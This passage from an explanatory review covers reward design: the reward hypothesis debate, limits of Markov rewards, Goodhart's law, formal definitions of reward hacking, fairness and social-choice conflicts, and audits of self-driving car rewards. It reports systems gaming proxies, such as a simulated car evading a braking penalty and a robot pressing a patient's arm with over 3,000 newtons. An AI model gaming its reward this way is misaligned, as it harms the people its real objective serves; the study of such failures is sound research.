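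A limit on average risk also breaks continuity, as well as independence. At the junction in the previous section, the (risk, delay) scores were A (1, 9), B (6, 6) and C (9, 1). Suppose the designer wants the shortest delay with an average risk of at most 6. She prefers B to C, because C exceeds the limit. Now suppose she mixes each with an equal chance of A. The mixture with B averages (3.5, 7.5), and the mixture with C averages (5, 5). Both meet the limit and the mixture with C has the shorter delay, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such limits can fall outside their definition of a goal. The designer could reply that she wants a limit on a fleet's average risk, and that the independence axiom is too strict.

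### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assign utilities to complete outcomes, such as a whole trip. Reinforcement learning instead assigns a reward to each step and maximises the expected total. In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising this expected total, a claim now known as the *reward hypothesis*.

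Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), proposing that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to handle objects, predict tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

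Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss the options in dents and that no single number can represent strict priority. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and can explain a decision by describing the trade-off it made. They add that the engineers of a self-driving car are probably not experts in ethics or law, so whoever is responsible for the car needs to see the available trade-offs between travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips.

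The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and his co-authors mainly ask whether maximising a reward can produce capable behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it can for some abilities, and they describe evolution as a process that optimises only reproductive fitness but has produced animals with many separate drives. Whether a reward can express what people want is a separate question, and it matters more if the pebble collector is as capable as Silver and his co-authors expect. Even with separate objectives, the car still needs a rule for choosing a trade-off, although people can inspect the options first and revise the rule later.

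*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals that cannot be compared or have no common measure. Someone who thinks no number of saved minutes can be weighed against a death has a goal of this kind.

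### What a reward for each step can express

Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. This holds under each of their three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of complete runs.

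One of their examples can be adapted to driving. A car on a private estate drives along two stretches of road. It may keep to the left or to the right, as long as it does the same on both. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right on the first stretch, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ the rewards on the second. If both acceptable policies are to be optimal, they must have the same return, $M$:

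$$l_1 + l_2 = r_1 + r_2 = M$$

The two policies that switch sides have returns of $l_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + l_2$. These add up to $2M$, and neither can be higher than $M$, so both equal $M$. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes switching sides optimal too. The designer can avoid the problem by picking a side herself, or by including the side used on the first stretch in the car's description of its current situation so that the reward can penalise a switch.

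Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

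Bowling and colleagues identify what a Markov reward requires beyond the four original axioms. Write $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by the gamble $A$. Their fifth axiom requires the difference in value between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ to be $\gamma(t)$ times the difference between $A$ and $B$, where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. Earlier events can make later ones matter less, but they cannot reverse a preference. The rule about keeping to one side breaks this axiom, because the better choice on the second stretch depends on the choice on the first. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give a utility function with

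$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

for every sequence of steps $h$. In their account, the reward hypothesis is true of goals that satisfy the axioms and false of the rest. This moves the dispute to whether people's goals should satisfy them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives only if that rule is a weighted sum. They require the full ranking to match because, they argue, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly. Strict priority fails this requirement, as do maximising the worst objective and maximising one objective subject to a limit on another, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. If the designer only needs one policy to be optimal, and that policy always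 acts the same way in the same situation, a suitable Markov reward always exists. A large finite weight can reproduce strict priority's choice from a finite list because it only has to meet this weaker requirement.

Skalse and Abate also study risk aversion. Suppose a designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists usually model this by maximising the expected value of a function that flattens out, such as the square root, which gives 2.24 for the certain return and 1.66 for the gamble. The value of each step then depends on the rewards that came before it. A reward of 9 raises the square root of the return from 0 to 3 at the start of a run, but only from 4 to 5 if the car already has 16. A Markov reward cannot reflect this difference because it must give the same number in both cases.

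Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse functions of another reward's return across all possible runs. The proof assumes that each step's reward counts at least half as much as the previous one's, which is nearly always true in practice. This result contradicts the claim in "Reward is enough" that a single reward can represent risk aversion, unless the state includes the return so far. Bowling and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward can exist in particular environments, but object that writing it would require detailed knowledge of the environment and that it would not work in others.

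These failures have two causes. Strict priority and limits on average risk violate the axioms of expected utility, so no utility function can represent them, even one that depends on the full history. Keeping to one side and avoiding risky returns are compatible with those axioms, so one number is enough if it can depend on the past.

Goals about what a system *could* do are also hard to express as a reward. A designer might want a car always to be able to stop before the next bend, whether or not it does. Its ability to stop depends on the brakes and the road surface as well as on its position and speed. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment, but that in general no single reward can do so in all of them, so a reward written for dry roads could be wrong on ice.

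### Leaving an objective out

Designers may also leave an objective out because they forget it or cannot measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this eventually makes people worse off. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but a constraint such as limited time or attention prevents them from having unlimited amounts of everything. A system receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

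If the system settles at the highest possible proxy score, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which would raise the score.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The system then increases both measured attributes equally and reduces both omitted ones equally.

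| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting point, while the proxy score rises throughout. Someone who checked the results only during the first half would conclude that the proxy worked well.

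The floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total value can fall below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last or requires giving up more of the others. If gaining a unit of revenue always meant losing one unit of diversity, and the revenue was always worth twice as much as the diversity, sacrificing diversity would be the right choice and optimising revenue would do no harm.

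Real systems often depart from these assumptions. The model assumes that the system can gain by reducing any omitted attribute, but in practice reducing some of them also lowers the proxy. For example, a taxi service that optimises revenue has a reason to avoid harsh braking if uncomfortable passengers stop using the service. Training also stops at some point, and stopping halfway gives the best result in the table. Designers can revise the proxy too. The theorem applies most directly to a powerful system that pursues a fixed proxy for a long time, and it gives little indication of how soon the harm begins.

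Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably designed proxy is then a real gain, but the system must be able to identify the omitted attributes. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. If the system might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

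The general pattern is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. Choosing the option with the highest score partly selects for errors in the measurement, so the car with the best simulated safety record is probably less safe than its record suggests. A relationship that holds under normal conditions may break down at extremes. The measure may be a result of meeting the goal, so that raising it directly does not advance the goal. Finally, other people may manipulate the measure once something depends on it.

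### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the true reward. They call the two rewards *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

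Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but does harm.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, the proxy sometimes gives two policies the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

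That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half has an average return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the worse policy now scores higher under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all randomised policies are available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Outside these two cases, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

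Considering only policies with near-best proxy scores does not help, because small changes are still possible among them. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, but finding it requires knowing a good deal about the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter that pair. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue doing so. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

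*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practical concerns. Hacking occurs when a proxy is correlated with the true reward under an existing policy, but optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than that policy did. If the proxy in the recommender example met this correlation condition at the start, the fall in total value from 16 to 14.1 would count as hacking. If the total had started at 14, finishing at 14.1 would not count, although it is well below the possible 20. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, calls it less strict than the 2022 one, and proves that its method of correcting a proxy can rule out this kind of hacking. Under the 2022 definition, correcting a proxy could not rule out hacking unless the corrected proxy ranked all randomised policies exactly as the true reward did, or one of the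 two rewards was trivial.

### Requirements that no loss can meet together

Some requirements conflict even when the designer has left nothing out and can measure everything. Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag drivers who will make a claim in the next five years, and wants it to treat two groups of drivers equally. A flag should be equally reliable in both groups. The model should miss the same share of the drivers who will claim, and it should wrongly flag the same share of those who won't. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, showed that these quantities are linked:

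$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group that will claim. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged drivers who claim. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of claimants the model fails to flag. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-claimants it flags. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs generally have to differ too. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 drivers, both with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

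| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who will claim | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Drivers who won't claim | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A careful driver in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. The insurer could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 30% by wrongly flagging 210 people there, but then only half the flags in that group would be correct, compared with 70% in the first.

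All three requirements can hold if the base rates are equal or if the model never flags anyone wrongly, which is true of a perfect model. A model that flags nobody also avoids the conflict, because its PPV is undefined, but it is useless. Better predictions narrow the gap between the false-positive rates without closing it. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the rates are still 10% and 4.3%. The insurer can add a penalty to the loss for each kind of inequality, but the weights only determine which requirements the model violates and by how much. Searching over more designs sometimes removes a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it cannot remove this conflict, because the conflict follows from arithmetic.

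### Combining many people's objectives

So far, one designer or organisation has decided what counts as a good result. When several people's preferences matter, it can be hard to obtain even a consistent ranking. Suppose three passengers share a taxi and rank three routes, X, Y and Z. Ann prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Majority voting produces a cycle, which breaks transitivity, so no loss function can represent it.

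In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required the group to prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and its ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that satisfy these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

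Arrow's theorem requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but on some questions people's rankings follow a restricted pattern. If the options run from the most cautious driving style to the fastest, and each person likes a style less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the middle one when everyone's favourites are lined up from most cautious to fastest.

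Arrow's rules also use only the order of each person's preferences and ignore their strength. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that uses more information. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, the theorem assumes that each person and the group as a whole have utility functions of the kind described by von Neumann and Morgenstern. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles if each person's expected utility is the same under both. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If the group must also follow unanimous preferences, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or positive.

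Harsanyi's theorem permits a single objective for many people but does not supply the weights. Suppose a car's shortcut through a residential street raises a passenger's utility by 1 and lowers a resident's by 0.8. With equal weights, the car takes the shortcut. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so doubling all the resident's utilities describes the same preferences, but her loss becomes 1.6 and the car stays on the main road. An engineer who changes minutes to seconds can correct the weight by dividing it by 60, but no such conversion exists between two people's utilities. Someone has to judge how much each person's gains and losses count, and designers who train a reward model on many people's pooled choices also make this judgement, often without stating it.

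In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum also ignores whether people have a fair chance. Suppose a taxi has one seat left, and Ann and Bob would benefit from it equally. With equal weights, giving it to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin all have the same expected total. Many people would prefer the coin toss, but the independence axiom rules this out, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes must be as good as either. Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over, and should have its own utility. The group's objective must then depend on how the seat was allocated as well as on who got it.

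## Audits of reward functions written for self-driving cars

Papers that train driving software by reinforcement learning usually include at least an outline of the reward function, so other researchers can work out which trade-offs it makes. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the reward functions in 19 such papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for details the papers left out.

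### What a driving reward has to cover

Knox and colleagues list eight objectives for a drive: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car, such as pollution. Stakeholders include passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, cyclists, pedestrians, residents along the route and society as a whole. How much each stakeholder counts may depend on who makes the car and where it drives, so a reward function that suits one city may not suit another.

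They found no research on measuring how well a reward serves these people, so they wrote eight simpler checks. These checks can show that a reward is wrong, but not what the right one would be. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Driving example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | A penalty for changing lanes keeps the car next to a swerving lorry |
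| 2. Preferences that people would reject | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| 3. Too much tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking even with a crash every few trips |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The car drives in circles to collect a reward for distance |
| 5. Missing objectives | Nothing counts against harsh braking, so the ride is rough |
| 6. Objectives counted twice | Penalties for collisions and for repair bills both cover the same dent |
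| 7. Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the speed bonus until one test car drives well, then use the reward elsewhere |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper gives the penalty per time step but not the length of a step |

### Rewarding a style of driving

A car rewarded only for arriving may never arrive while it is still steering at random, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour they think will help. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, and judged two others borderline. Some reward functions gave the car points for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead.

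Habits such as staying in the middle of the lane are usually sensible, but a car that optimises them strongly will keep to them when they are wrong. In one of the papers, about a racing game, the researchers noticed that their cars did not follow the best line round the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of it. Real objectives also conflict, but giving up some of one for enough of another can make the drive better overall, which is not true of giving up a better drive to stay in the middle of the lane.

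Some forms of shaping are provably harmless. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose there is no discount, so $\gamma = 1$, and the potential is minus the remaining distance in kilometres. The car then gains a point for each kilometre towards its destination and loses a point for each kilometre away from it, so driving in circles earns nothing. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the designer sets the potential to zero however the run ends, a car that arrives, one that crashes and one that stays parked until time runs out all receive the same total. The shaping can guide learning along the way,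 but it can't change which policy is best.

Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or offered a guarantee of this kind, and only three reported the returns their cars achieved. When such a car crashes often, a reader can't easily tell whether it failed to maximize its reward or successfully maximized a badly designed one.

### Crash or park

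Comparing two drives is often easier than scoring either one. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and assumed that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions seemed to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes the higher score.

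| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Crowded streets (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| City driving, two-level planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
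| City driving, end-to-end (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

(The crash score for crowded streets follows from the published formula. The paper prints −515.71, which does not fit its own final result.)

The penalties for crashing are tiny compared with the rewards for moving. The 2017 city reward gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Ten times a second, the 2018 city reward gives the car points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. It deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, which the car earns back in a sixth of a second at 60 km/h.

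All nine rewards score arriving higher than crashing, mostly because a crash ends the run and the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip. They therefore encourage safe driving when the car is capable of it. The flawed rewards favor the wrong choice when the car can't drive safely, for example in heavy snow, because setting off and crashing still scores higher than staying at home. Knox and colleagues also say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game, and excluding it leaves six failures among eight rewards.

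The results depend on assumptions, such as a trip length of 1 km where a paper gave none. Knox and colleagues also sum rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted them in training. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results, and most of the gaps in the table are wide enough to make that plausible.

Comparing a single pair of drives is a narrow test of a reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison to many possible behaviours, measuring how closely the reward function's ranking of them matches a person's. The paper warns that this measure can mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they want.

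### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward that prefers parking to crashing may still accept a great many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculate its indifference point, which exists by the continuity axiom. Suppose a designer gives 100 points for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the car arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and parking are equally good when

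$$100\,p - 100\,(1-p) = 0$$

so $p = 0.5$. The car makes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for each crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the distance, so

$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is 1.5 trip lengths. The reward therefore favours driving over parking if the car crashes less than once every 1.5 trip lengths, although a designer might well have thought equal and opposite scores for arriving and crashing were balanced.

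The same calculation gives $p = 0.835$ for the junction reward, or about five successful turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so a crash every 110 metres is acceptable under this reward. The acceptable rate is about one crash per kilometre under the reward for crowded streets, and one crash per trip under the other seven rewards.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with police-reported crashes in the United States. Drivers aged 16–17 crash most often per kilometre, and the researchers estimated that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37. None of the reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest, written for crowded streets, allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as such a driver would have.

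The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor bumps and a 20-metre turn at a junction is more dangerous than 20 metres of open road. But even if all crashes happened at junctions and junctions made up only 2% of the distance driven, the standard for the junction reward would change by a factor of 50, while the gap between that reward and the drunk-teenager standard is a factor of about 18,000.

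The same formula gives the penalty that a human-level crash rate would require. If a crash scores $-C$ and the other scores stay the same, the indifference point is where

$$C = 100 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

By the figures above, a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per crash and a sober one about 75,000 km. If each trip is 10 km long and earns 100 points, a sober teenager makes about 7,500 successful trips per crash, so the penalty has to be about 750,000 points. For the drunk teenager, it is about 20,000. With trips of 1 km, both penalties would be ten times as large, because the car would earn the same 100 points for a tenth of the distance.

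A crash penalty of 750,000 can cause a self-driving car to learn to stay parked. Early in training, the car might crash on every second trip, for an average score of about −375,000. Even after it has improved to one crash in 100 trips, its average is about −7,400, while staying parked scores 0. Staying parked is the right decision given how badly the car drives at that point, but it stops the car from gaining the experience that would make it a better driver.

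This gives designers a practical reason to choose small penalties. Knox and colleagues object that a penalty small enough for a car that has just begun learning will be too small once the car has improved. They suggest starting with either a policy that already drives reasonably well or a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car learns. In the second approach, the small penalty is temporary shaping, and the final reward still reflects the risk that people would accept.

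### Loopholes and gaps

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, such as a reward for driving in circles, perhaps because the designers had already noticed and removed them. Smaller loopholes are harder to see. One way to test for them is to take a recorded drive that contains odd behaviour, remove that behaviour with as few other changes as possible, and score both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably encourages the odd behaviour.

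All ten rewards omitted at least one of the eight objectives, by a count the auditors call highly subjective. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. These details affect how the reward trades one objective against another. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 point a second if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but only 0.1 points a second if it lasts a second. The crash penalty stays the same, so delay matters ten times as much relative to a crash when the steps are shorter.

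### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues accept this method when watching the car changes the designer's view of good driving, or when the designer is adjusting shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward. Otherwise, the designer may be changing the definition of good driving to suit one learning algorithm. The reward may then work badly with another algorithm, on other roads or after longer training.

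In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with them but not with others. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found signs of the same problem.

The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in its situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward over a run. Suppose a designer thinks it is good to be near the destination and gives the car a point for every second it spends within 50 metres of it. If arriving earns 10 points and ends the run, the car scores more by waiting round the corner for a minute than by driving straight there, even though each of the designer's judgements was reasonable.

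### An attempt to write a better reward

Knox and colleagues also tried to define three of the objectives themselves. They considered measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed, but this gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much rather use the second taxi. A better measure would depend on what the passenger could do at each drop-off point, but a car is unlikely to know whether someone is going to a chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

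Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, which have no obvious common unit, and these penalties leave out the harm to other people. Surveys of passengers' experience are disruptive, and people report their feelings unreliably. Whether passengers use the service again might be a better measure. Knox and colleagues also doubt that adding the objectives together is always right, since a trip might count as a success only if the car arrives without crashing.

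Their most developed proposal is to express every objective in money, so that they can be added without separate weights. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including the value of things that nobody sells. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020, so removing a one-in-ten-million risk of a death was worth $1.16. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a car should accept a delay of up to about three and a half minutes to remove that risk.

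A reward measured in money still has weights, because each price is an exchange rate. The advantage of using money is that people outside the design team can look up many of the prices and argue about them. Knox and colleagues suggest basing other prices on what people would pay, but that amount depends partly on how much money they have. A reward function that priced quiet streets this way would give a car less reason to avoid poor neighbourhoods than rich ones. Knox and colleagues left a complete set of prices and a finished reward function to future work.

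### Later reviews and newer rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems in a larger group of papers. They list 13 publications that add the terms of the reward without weights and nine that use hand-tuned weights. They criticise simple addition for giving safety and progress equal weight. However, the size of each term acts as a weight even when the formula contains none. The junction reward, for example, uses 10 points for a crash and 1 for arriving.

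Many of the rewards also had faults in individual terms. Twelve publications used a fixed penalty for any collision, whether the car scraped a post or hit a pedestrian at speed. Nine left out comfort, and two penalised hard braking, which could discourage an emergency stop. Terms for speed or distance travelled can reward a car for driving away from its destination. None of the reviewed rewards adapted to the driving context or accounted for costs such as fuel. The review includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, so it is only partly independent evidence. The review proposes replacing weights with rulebooks, which rank rules by priority.

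Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating rewards other than the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest using software that searches for dangerous traffic situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated designer and an algorithm that picked the next scene for testing the reward. Over six random starting scenes, the algorithm's choices led to better rewards than scenes picked at random or because they looked difficult. In one revealing scene, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars.

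Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that most studies still concentrate on specific driving tasks. Researchers usually design rewards for following another car or staying in lane around a desired speed. Such a reward can penalize standing still, which is why the parked car scored −3,711 in one of the tasks above.

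A reward function from 2026 still fails several of the checks. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to respond to requests for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. In fast mode, the car loses 50 points for a crash and 10 points for each second it stops without a reason, and it gains 3 points for each second it drives at the speed limit. Leaving aside the smaller terms, a car that drives at the limit for 17 seconds and then crashes scores 1 point, which is more than the 0 it would score if it were never switched on. Standing still without a reason for six seconds loses 60 points, which is more than the car would lose by crashing.

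The speed bonus is also an example of judging single steps instead of the total. A car at half the limit earns half as many points per second but takes twice as long, so if the run ends on arrival, the bonus adds up to the same total at any legal speed. Only the discount of 1% per second favours the faster car. The car also earns 2 points for every second it waits at a red light, so a longer wait raises the undiscounted total. The paper does not state what ends a run, so it fails the eighth check.

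Braoui and colleagues chose the values by what they call "empirical fine-tuning", which exposed one loophole. An early version penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. When they shortened the distance, the car learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty. They replaced the distance rule with an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, so that the software could treat stopping as following another vehicle.

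The fast car had no collisions in 25 test runs. Its average speeds and times imply that the runs covered less than 40 km in total. A car that crashed once every 40 km on average would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing all 25 runs without a crash, so the tests can't show whether the small crash penalty produced a car that drives as safely as a person.

One paper can't establish how common these faults are now, but people still design reward functions by trial and error, and researchers have begun to automate the process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several reward functions for a simulated robot, trains the robot on them, and revises the most successful ones. In one round, eight reward functions for a button-pressing task produced success rates from 0% to 89%. Most of the generated functions were weighted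 sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

Some policies scored well but behaved badly. Nine of 67 policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scratched a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had co-written the paper, but the force was measured and does not depend on their judgement.

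Nearly all the rewards in these audits come from research in simulators, where a crash harms nobody and the aim is often to compare learning algorithms. Companies that run self-driving cars do not publish their reward functions, so outsiders cannot apply the checks to them. A company's reward might pass every check, or it might fail some without making the cars dangerous if other parts of the system, such as fixed limits on what the car may do, prevent the behaviour the reward would encourage.

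## Experiments: weighted sums compared with other ways of combining objectives

An audit can reveal a bad trade-off in a reward function, but it can't show whether combining the same objectives differently would have produced a better system. To test that, researchers train systems using different ways of combining the objectives and compare the results. Most of these experiments use networks that learn several tasks at once, and a smaller number use simulated cars.

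### One network with several losses

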